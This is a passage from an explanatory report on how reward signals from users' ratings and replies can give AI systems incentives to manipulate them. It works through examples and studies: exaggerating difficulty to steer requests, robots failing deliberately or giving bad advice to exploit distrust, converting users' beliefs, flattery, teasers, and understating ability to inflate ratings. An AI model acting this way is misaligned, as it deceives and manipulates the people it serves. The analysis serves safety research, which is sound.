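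The person's incentive remains even though the method uses no reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and how the model reads their replies, the log-ratio for the whole reply equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the user's own unstated reward for the reply and Z is a normalising term. On that account, the method implicitly maximises what the user values. If the budget user values being pleased at v = 0.7, the method would favour praising her budget, as her own ratings did.

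A real model won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, and the result depends on how it interprets the user's reply. If the user rejects an accurate correction, a model that tends to defer to users would assign that correction a lower probability after seeing the reply, and would learn to avoid making it. The objection would have little effect on a model that didn't defer. Because this method uses the model being trained to interpret the reply, an existing tendency to defer could reinforce itself.

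Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the other main tests rose too. The assistant's messages in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so the model in training had no influence on what the users said. It would have that influence if developers used the method on live conversations, as the researchers propose. They warn that training on users' messages may then reinforce evasive or misleading replies, and that the method doesn't separate harmless signals from manipulative ones. They suggest that adding principles to the prompt alongside the user's message might help the model interpret that message.

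The rewriting method of Jin and colleagues keeps the user's reaction further from the training objective. Before the model trains on a rewrite, a separate reward model compares it with the original reply, without the complaint as input, and the procedure discards the rewrite if it scores worse. If a user complained about an accurate correction and the rewrite dropped the correction, this check could catch it, provided that the reward model could detect the error. In a test of how well replies suited individual users, the method improved the model's win rate by 23.4 points with its quality checks and by 2.5 points without them.

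Jin and colleagues also used logged messages and had their own model regenerate the assistant's side of each conversation. They expect larger gains from a system that learns continually from its own users. Such a system would rewrite replies that drew complaints, but not replies that left the user content. If the assistant praised the faulty budget and the user never found the extra salary, she wouldn't complain, so the method would neither reward nor correct the praise. An honest correction that annoyed her could still come up for rewriting.

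## Steering what the person does next when the score ignores how they feel

Suppose a judge never reads the user's messages. She takes each of the assistant's replies separately and checks it for factual errors, so neither the user's mood nor the user's thanks can affect the score she gives a particular reply. But users also decide what to ask next, and some requests are harder to answer without errors than others. If an early message changes what the user wants or feels able to do, it changes which task the assistant faces next:

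message → mental state → next request → score of the next reply

A reward can therefore pay for changing the user even when it gives no weight to anything the user feels or says.

### Talking a user out of a hard request

A woman converting a van asks whether she could install a solar panel herself. The assistant can give her an accurate and encouraging answer, or it can exaggerate how difficult the wiring is and mention that shops sell ready-made battery packs.

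If she feels up to the job, she will next ask for a wiring diagram, which the assistant gets right half the time. Otherwise she will ask which battery pack to buy, which it gets right 90% of the time. She asks for the diagram with probability 0.8 after the encouraging answer and 0.2 after the discouraging one. The judge gives 1 to a reply without errors and 0 to any other. She always passes the encouraging answer, but she catches the exaggeration one time in ten, so the discouraging answer earns 0.9 on average. The expected totals for the two replies are

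encourage: 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.58

discourage: 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Discouraging her raises the average score per reply from 0.79 to 0.86 but lowers her chance of getting a correct wiring diagram from 0.4 to 0.1.

The discouraging answer loses 0.1 on the first reply and gains γ × 0.6 × 0.4 on the second, so it raises the total discounted score whenever γ is above about 0.42. Here γ is the discount factor, or how much credit the first reply gets for the second score, 0.6 is the change in the probability that she asks for the diagram, and 0.4 is how much higher the assistant scores on the easy request. If any of the three is zero, steering her does not raise the total.

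Discouraging her from asking for the diagram might be good for her, since a faulty wiring diagram can start a fire. The assistant could also do it honestly, by warning her that it often gets wiring wrong. If that warning scores 1 and lowers the probability that she asks for the diagram to 0.4, the total is 1.74, which is higher than the total for exaggerating. If the warning lowers the probability only to 0.5, the total is 1.70, which is lower than the total for exaggerating. Williams and colleagues found a related behaviour in an experiment where a model learned to talk simulated users out of booking, although the score there came from the users' own ratings.

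### A robot that builds trust with plastic bottles

Roboticists have worked through this kind of problem in more detail, and with real people. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot and a person clear a table holding three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team earns these points:

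| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points don't depend on what the person thinks of the robot. The model includes trust only as a hidden state, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7.

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed 222 people videos of the robot at work. For each object, participants chose whether to step in and then reported their trust. In the fitted model, an event e, such as a success with a bottle, moves trust from θ to a new value with mean α_e θ + β_e. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with larger falls when trust was high. Stepping in left trust unchanged or slightly lower.

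The model of behaviour starts from the person's estimate, b, of the chance that the robot will succeed with an object, which rises with trust. The person lets the robot continue with probability

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For the glass, the expression in brackets is 3b − 9(1 − b). If b rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of letting the robot continue rises from 0.14 to 0.86. For a bottle, the same rise in b moves it only from 0.65 to 0.71. Trust therefore matters a great deal for the glass and very little for the bottles, which makes the bottles a cheap way to build it. This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), and it has more parameters.

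The policy that maximises the team's expected points moves the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared a robot using this policy with one that planned as if trust had no effect on people's choices, and so went straight for the glass. Both robots always succeeded. The trust-building robot's teams scored significantly higher, both among 201 people online (p = 0.006) and among 20 people working with a real robot (p = 0.004). Online, its teammates stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the real-robot experiment, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

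Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because early successes raise trust more, so a robot that starts with the glass gains a lot of trust from the people who let it continue. The experiments are good evidence that the order of the tasks changes what people do, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing their trust.

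### Failing on purpose, and asking for help

Chen and colleagues then computed what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try now earns an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in. They also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose.

Under the best policy, the robot reaches for the can first. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. If the person steps in at the can, the robot doesn't need to fail. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised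 trust.

Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. They describe it as a way of matching trust to the robot's ability, but it leaves the person with a more accurate view of the robot's skill with glasses and a false view of its skill with bottles. Their robot couldn't speak. A conversational assistant could say that it would probably drop the glass, but the points don't depend on whether it lowers trust by saying so or by failing on purpose.

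A policy can also take account of trust without giving up reward to change it. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The robot succeeded with hard objects 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 1.25 points on average. Based on data from 33 people, the estimated probability that a supervisor would let it attempt a hard object was 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when trust was low. An attempt was therefore worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, compared with 1 for asking for help.

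The optimal policy was to ask for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. At that probability, attempting a hard object and asking for help have equal immediate rewards, so a robot that looked only one object ahead would have behaved the same way. This is a response incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and the policy shows no sign of giving up points now to change trust later.

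In a test with 18 new people, this policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked for help. People also trusted this policy more afterwards (50.7 against 44.9 on a survey scale), apparently as a side effect. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that asking for help with a hard object turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17.

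### Reverse psychology

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot learns to lower a person's trust in it. The two search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, and meeting a threat without it harms the person's health. The task reward counts only the lost time and health.

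Trust is α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 each time the advice is right and β by 20 each time it is wrong. The person follows the advice with probability equal to trust and otherwise does the opposite, which is the reverse psychology assumption.

Good advice leads to the right choice nine times in ten when trust is 0.9, and so does bad advice when trust is 0.1. At 0.5, the robot's advice has no influence. Very low trust is therefore about as useful to the robot as very high trust, and the robot gains by moving trust away from 0.5 in either direction. Bad advice to a distrustful person also lowers trust further, which makes the next piece of bad advice more likely to lead to the right choice.

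Trust also falls faster than it rises. If α and β are both 100, one correct recommendation raises trust from 0.5 to 0.52, and one wrong one lowers it to 0.45. The planner therefore gives bad advice even when trust is slightly above one half. This bias disappears at the last site because lower trust can no longer lead to later reward. The robot still reverses its advice there to anyone who already distrusts it.

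When trust started at 0.33 and the robot's scans were accurate, trust fell to an average of 0.22 by the end. These teams scored −768, better than the −798 of teams that started with trust at 0.67.

Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for recommendations that raise trust. The bonus was about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, while the right choice about the gear saves 44 to 49 points. With the bonus, the planner gave honest advice at most levels of trust until the last few sites. Teams whose trust started at 0.33 ended at 0.35, but their score fell to −833. For teams that started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only 3 points.

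The simulation's "trust-seeking reward" gave the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation matched the actual threat. It therefore rewarded accurate advice and did not require measuring trust. A bonus for trust itself would be a state-dependent reward, and a conversational assistant might earn it by sounding confident.

In a follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), the researchers say that it was still unclear how to design such a bonus, and they propose a way to limit its cost. They choose a function Φ that rises with the person's good experiences of the robot, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. When these bonuses are discounted and added up over N sites, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving

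γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The designer can therefore cap the loss of task reward by limiting how much Φ can vary at the end. In another simulation, a cap of 30 points made the robot honest at somewhat lower levels of trust than before, and a cap of 300 made it honest in most cases.

These results depend on how people behave when they distrust a robot. The manipulation disappeared when Guo, Shi and Yang assumed that a distrustful person ignores the advice and uses their own judgement, because the robot then does best by being accurate and trusted. But if the planner treated the person's information as better than its own, it assigned a higher value to low trust. A robot that wrongly assumed reverse psychology also did badly, scoring −809 in the low-trust case, compared with −711 under the correct assumption.

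Neither paper tested its planner on people. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that used a similar search task with 54 people, but its planner assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement. In the second experiment, trust averaged 0.65 with a robot that adopted each person's priorities and 0.42 with one that kept its own, yet team performance did not differ significantly. The incentive to change trust may therefore be weak in some tasks, even when trust changes a lot.

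### When the incentive disappears

In the van example, either of two changes to training removes the gain from discouraging the user. If her second message is fixed in advance, the first reply can't affect which request comes next. If training credits each reply only with its own score, γ is zero and the accurate answer scores higher, 1 to 0.9.

Using logged conversations doesn't by itself hold the user's turns fixed in this sense. Jiang and colleagues fit their model of future returns to logs. If discouraging messages in those logs tended to come before easy requests, the model would learn to predict higher returns for discouraging messages. Jin and colleagues score each candidate reply at a fixed point in a log, with nothing after it, which meets both conditions.

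Training can favour learners that raise later scores even when it is meant to give them no credit for doing so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learners in a game where cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by a full point. A learner with γ = 0 should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did. But learners often cooperated when they were trained side by side and the worst fifth were repeatedly replaced with copies of the best fifth, because this selection favoured those whose earlier choices had set up good rewards.

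A company could do the same by accident if it trained several versions of an assistant without credit for later scores and kept the one with the highest average score. It would choose the version that discourages the van owner (0.86) over the honest one (0.79).

Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without any selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, again with γ = 0, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually cooperates is usually in the good situations its earlier cooperation created, and the algorithm credits its current action for them. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner gets the later benefit, largely solved the problem in these small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

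Removing credit for later scores can also stop a model from learning. When Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward, the rewards were often too sparse and training quickly collapsed.

Much current training of assistants that use software tools meets neither condition. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer replies live while the agent works on a task such as an airline booking. The standard method gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0 based on the final state of the database and assigns that reward to every message in the conversation.

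A target set in advance limits what the agent can gain by steering. *LOGIGEN* (2026), another system of this kind, counts a conversation as a success only if the final database matches a stored target. An agent that talks a customer out of a booking gets no reward if the target includes the booking. It still gains by getting the customer to reveal details and approve the right actions, which is mostly what a customer would want. Real customers have no stored target, and if the company infers one from what they finally ask for, an agent can again gain by talking them into an easier request.

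## When the person's standards of judgement change too

A customer may be glad afterwards that an agent talked him into an easier request. But if the conversation also changed his idea of a good result, it is harder to know how much to rely on his satisfaction when judging the agent.

A person can value a mental state. Someone who is nervous before an interview wants to be calmer, still wants this once she is calm, and can say whether the assistant helped. Her standard for judging her mood stays the same even though her mood changes.

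The mental state that changes can also be the standard by which a person judges outcomes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health, because in training this led to higher satisfaction than nagging did. Alice later tells it to ignore her original instruction and order fast food. She is now truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

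The POMDP models a change in Alice's preferences the same way as a change in her mood, because h includes both. This is enough to work out what a policy gains by changing her, but not to decide whether the score she gives now should count for more than the score she would have given before.

### A reward function for every state of mind

The dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues keeps both scores. It has five parts:

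M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions the AI system can take, and Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person could be in. The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) describes how an action changes the world and the person together. R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score the person would give a step when in state θ, and each θ has its own such function.

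We can score a step under a different θ from the one the person was in when it happened. For example, we can use Alice's standards from her first day to score the fast food she orders a month later, or her later standards to score the salads she ate at the start.

Roughly, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person in state θ. It therefore reflects the person's beliefs, biases and passing emotions as well as their preferences. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows all these functions and the transition rule. This is unrealistic, but it helps their argument because any remaining difficulty can't be due to ignorance of what people want.

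A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The same θ judges every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

Bob, whom a system can win over to conspiracy theories, is an example. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. He scores its actions as follows:

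| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, ordinary Bob gives 100 to a system that never shows him conspiracy theories and −1,000 to one that always does. Converted Bob gives the first system −1,000 and the second 1,000, and no policy is best for both versions of Bob.

### Judging at the time and judging at the end

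To train a policy, a developer has to reduce these scores to one total. *Real-time reward* has the person judge each step by the standards held at that step:

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the reward is −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100(H − 2). If it does nothing, the total is 10H.

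| Horizon H | Always influence Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob is optimal when the horizon is three steps or longer, because his approval in the two steps after his conversion outweighs his one objection before it.

*Final reward* has the person judge every step by the standards held at the end:

U_final = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

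Influencing Bob now earns more reward than doing nothing, even at a horizon of one. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns 100, because he is a believer by the time he judges it, and doing nothing earns 10. Over H steps the totals are 100H and 10H. The objection that subtracted 100 under real-time reward no longer occurs.

Under real-time reward, a policy that changes someone's standards is still scored by their original standards until the change happens. Under final reward, only the person's final standards count, and the policy helps shape them. Carroll and colleagues therefore call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence.

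Final reward can even favour changing a person and then changing them back. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but is unhappy once he becomes one. The best policy under final reward pushes him into poetry at every step except the last. He then returns to his old ambition and approves of his life as a poet, though he disliked it at the time.

Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to a participant's thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, and final reward to a participant's single rating of the whole conversation at the end. The comparison relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the log reveals the person's cognitive state. By the earlier averaging argument for f̄, the incentive exists even if the log doesn't reveal that state.

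Thumbs ratings match real-time reward only approximately. In the formula for U_RT, the person judges a message by the standards they held before it affected them, but real users press the button after reading. If the first conspiracy theory has already converted Bob, he gives it 100 instead of −100, so influencing him is rewarded even at a horizon of one. Ratings after each reply therefore reflect the person's earlier standards only when the change in standards takes longer than one message.

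End-of-conversation ratings may also be less permissive than final reward. A person who remembers being upset at the start might still rate the conversation lower because of it, whereas final reward scores the start entirely by their new standards.

Judging at the end is defensible because people often understand an experience better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated them into that judgement, and suggests requiring their approval both before and after. Bob's conversion fails this stricter test because ordinary Bob never approves of it.

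### Adding up scores from different selves

Another weakness of real-time reward is that it adds scores from different states of mind as if they were on the same scale. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the numbers would fit a user who becomes a generous rater whenever the assistant compliments her. In her ordinary state, she gives 5 to a plain reply and 0 to one with a compliment. In her generous state, she gives them 25 and 20 respectively. She prefers plain replies in both states, so this case isn't normatively ambiguous.

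Yet over ten replies, an assistant that never compliments her gets a real-time reward of 50, while one that compliments her in every reply but the last gets 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Under final reward, the best policy is to give nine plain replies and then a compliment just before she rates the conversation, which gets 9 × 25 + 20 = 245. Both objectives reward the assistant for raising her scores, though she doesn't want the compliments in either state.

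A defender of real-time reward could answer that the scores in the example were wrong. If conversion is really bad for Bob, ordinary Bob should give it a score low enough to prevent it. Over 100 steps, that score would have to be below −8,900, since Bob's 99 steps as a believer earn 9,900 and doing nothing earns only 1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that this is strategic voting. If ordinary Bob may set his scores with the total in mind, so may converted Bob, and each would keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's.

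### What a longer horizon does

In Bob's case, influence became worthwhile when the horizon reached three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP, which has finitely many states and actions and deterministic outcomes. The person starts in cognitive state θ_A. If the system takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state of the world, the person moves to the only other cognitive state, θ_B, and cannot return.

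Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the long-run average of real-time reward per step when policy π starts from s and θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT(first h steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s_B the state just after the influence action. Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max_{π′} r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where ε is a positive number and π′ ranges over the policies that never change the person, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies under real-time reward change the person.

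If the changed person can be made to give higher scores on average, changing them eventually raises the total score, because the number of points lost in making the change is fixed while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses 5,000 points and then adds one extra point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 5,000 steps.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. A version of Bob who stayed converted would meet its conditions, with a long-run average of 100 against 10. The assumption that the change is permanent matters more when influence wears off and renewing it sacrifices a lot of reward, as may be the case with moods. A policy would then have to make that sacrifice repeatedly, and the gains might never make up for it.

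Besides giving influence more time to increase reward, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a policy trained on three-message episodes can't learn to bring about a change that takes ten messages. A longer horizon can also include later losses of reward caused by influence, so that some influence no longer increases the total.

Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example illustrates this last effect. Clickbait is optimal at a horizon of one step but loses its advantage when the disillusioned user's later scores also count.

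A chatbot might do something similar by ending replies with a teaser, such as a promise to reveal the one mistake that ruins most job applications. Suppose a plain reply earns 2 and a teaser earns 3, but a user who has fallen for a teaser gives every later reply 1. With a horizon of one reply, the teaser earns more. With a horizon of two, using the teaser first earns 3 + 1 = 4, while a plain reply followed by a teaser earns 2 + 3 = 5.

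The best policy for a two-reply conversation therefore saves the teaser for the end, when there are no later scores to lose. An assistant that always looks two replies ahead never uses the teaser, because at every turn it plans a plain reply now and a teaser next. Carroll and colleagues find the same difference in their clickbait example. "Horizon" can mean the length of an episode or the distance a planner looks ahead, and the incentives near the end of a conversation depend on which it is.

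YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could also let a system learn how to make its users addicted, which takes longer than a single recommendation. A given kind of influence doesn't always become steadily more or less attractive as the horizon grows. In one example they constructed, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile from 16 onwards.

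It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. A recommender may choose each video separately, without planning ahead, by picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. After each round, its developers retrain the predictor on the sessions the latest version produced. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a form of reinforcement learning, and that with accurate enough predictions it converges on the policy that is best over the whole session. By the same reasoning, if a company picked each reply by the predicted chance that the user returns next week, and kept retraining the predictor, it would be training with a horizon of at least a week.

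### Why putting θ in the state doesn't settle the matter

The POMDP already makes h part of the state, and in an appendix Carroll and colleagues consider defining one reward function for the enlarged state. This removes the ambiguity only if the definition also specifies which cognitive state's verdict to use. Each step now leads from (s_t, θ_t) to (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}), and the reward function has to give it a single number even if the person would judge it differently in the two cognitive states. Using the verdict under θ_t gives real-time reward, with the results already seen for Bob, and nothing in the notation favours θ_t over θ_{t+1}.

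They also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any rule for scoring a whole history, including the person's changing states. The construction treats the history so far as the state and gives the score as a reward at the end. A single reward function can therefore represent real-time reward, final reward or any other such rule, so the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

Suppose the right policy is to leave Bob alone but to let the AI personal trainer nudge its tired client. The two examples have the same payoffs, so a rule based only on their mathematical structure will be wrong about one of them. This argument depends on leaving out whatever makes the examples different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could represent everything relevant in practice.

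Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put some of the missing information back. Their model has separate variables for preferences, θ_t, and for beliefs about the world, b_t. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that meet certain constraints. One is that mistakes in the beliefs that shape preferences must not grow on average:

E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t)

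Converting Bob would break this rule, but nudging someone off the couch might not, so the model can treat the two cases differently. Another constraint limits how far and how fast preferences may change compared with a baseline, which in education might be the effect of a human tutor. A third requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by their preferences at the end. On its own, this third constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, since a policy could satisfy it by changing the person's preferences.

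Alice is a harder case for this model. If the assistant soothed her with false claims about fast food, the rule about beliefs forbids it. If it only led her to care less about her health and more about enjoying dinner, she has made no factual mistake, and whether the model allows this influence depends on where the designer sets the cap. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the caps, the baseline or the measures of change, and they concede that the right policy can't be fully determined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They haven't tested the proposal on people or in simulation.

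*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites another approach, Pettigrew's view that rational choice should combine the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves. It points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives future selves no weight. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off, although faster updating might offset some of the damage.

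For Bob, let w be the weight on his converted self and 1 − w the weight on his ordinary self. Each step of influence is worth 100w − 100(1 − w), and each step of doing nothing is worth 10(1 − w) − 100w. Influence scores higher if converted Bob gets just over a third of the weight (w above about 0.35). Weighting avoids having to choose one self's verdict over the other's, but it still requires deciding how much each counts and putting their scores on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues add that ordinary Bob's low score for conversion presumably already reflects how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

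People's standards also shift without AI's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, and others were just inconsistent.

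Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that choices alone don't reveal the cause of a change. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) also says it is difficult in practice to tell legitimate preference change from undue influence. If users' standards moved after a month with an assistant, its developer would need a comparison group without the assistant to know how much of the shift it caused. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the shift was for the better.

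A fixed evaluator avoids the disagreement between the two Alices by applying a third set of standards. If an annotator's guidelines require the assistant to keep to the user's original plan, the assistant gains nothing by changing what Alice wants, as long as her replies don't affect the score. But if Alice thinks it over and sensibly decides that her diet was too strict, the annotator will mark the assistant down for listening to her.

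## Participant raters compared with outside annotators

Alice may know whether she gave up her diet after thinking it over or because the assistant soothed her, while an annotator has only her messages. But the assistant also helped create the mood and trust Alice has when she rates it. Either difference can make her rating diverge from an annotator's, but the first is a reason to train on participants' ratings and the second is a reason to train on annotators' ratings.

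Suppose a man asks an assistant why his boiler keeps losing pressure. He follows its instructions, and an hour later the pressure has dropped again. He knows the advice failed, but an annotator who reads the log sees clear and plausible instructions. The man is a better judge than the annotator because only he knows what he wanted and whether the answer worked. To the extent that his rating depends on this knowledge, the assistant can raise the rating only by giving advice that suits him and works.

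The assistant was also patient and funny, and he gives it four stars although the boiler still leaks. Some of those stars come from his induced state (the mood, trust and expectations that the conversation produced in him), so an assistant can earn them without solving the user's problem.

The line between the two isn't always clear. After the assistant's praise convinced the user that her budget was right, she would have said she knew the answer had worked, but her belief came from the assistant. This report counts only true beliefs as private knowledge. A person's wants are harder to classify if the conversation changed them, as it did for Alice.

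### Evidence that ratings depend on induced states

People's overall judgement of an experience can depend on a few moments of it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long trial. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds as the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of the students still found painful. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

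The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. Discomfort was almost equal in the two trials after 60 seconds (8.44 and 8.34 on a scale from 0 to 14), and in the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a replication without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

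Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. They describe an earlier study in which people read records of someone else's discomfort, rated every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. The readers judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. Averaging the worst and last ratings gives (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the longer series and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the shorter one. The worst and final ratings together explained 94% of the variation in the readers' judgements, and the length of the episode explained only 3% more.

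A policy whose users rate it once, at the end, could exploit this. After a bad exchange, it could add a few milder minutes before the user rates it, and get a higher rating without fixing anything. Doctors can do something similar, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of extending a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant.

Outsiders also judge this way. The people who preferred 2-5-8-4 were reading a record, much as annotators do, and doctors and nurses who attended colonoscopies also judged their patients' discomfort by its worst and final moments. An annotator may therefore reward a pleasant ending too, if the log shows it. But people may judge conversations by a different rule from the one they use for cold water. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues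 (2024) predicted users' overall satisfaction with a conversation better when they gave more weight to the early turns.

Expectations also affect how a result feels. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had people learn from experience how likely different choices were to win, while the size of the reward varied independently. Participants' happiness from moment to moment depended on whether they won, relative to the chance of winning they had learned to expect.

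If ratings behave in the same way, an assistant can raise them by lowering expectations first. Suppose it can find the fault in a user's spreadsheet 70% of the time. The user gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, plus half the difference between that result and the chance of success they expected. If the assistant honestly puts its chances at 70%, a success earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15 and a failure earns 0 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35. If it says 40%, a success earns 1.30 and a failure −0.20. The averages are

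honest forecast: 0.7 × 1.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70

gloomy forecast: 0.7 × 1.30 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.85

The assistant finds no more faults than before, but it gains 0.15 in reward by understating its ability. On average, the gain is half the amount by which the true chance exceeds the stated one, so the assistant gains nothing if its forecast is accurate and loses reward if it overstates its chance.

The gain would probably shrink for returning users, because they would learn how often the assistant really succeeds. A very pessimistic forecast might make the user give up before the assistant had tried. Blain and Rutledge measured happiness, not ratings of a service, so the weight of one half is only an illustration. *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a review of research on mood, argues that mood depends on the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. If so, several small pleasant surprises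 could raise a rating that the user gives much later.

### The same conversations rated from inside and outside

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared participants' ratings of chatbots with outside annotators' ratings of the same conversations. They started with 1,920 conversations between crowd workers and four chatbots. Each worker received an emotion and a situation to act out, chatted for six turns and then rated the chatbot. Three outside annotators per conversation later answered the same questions from the logs.

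For individual conversations, the annotators' ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.32. GPT-4, given the logs and detailed instructions, produced ratings with a rank correlation of 0.58 with the participants'. The correlations were much higher for the chatbots' average scores, at 0.97 for annotators and 0.99 for GPT-4. Annotators may therefore be good enough to identify a much better chatbot, but a reward has to score individual conversations.

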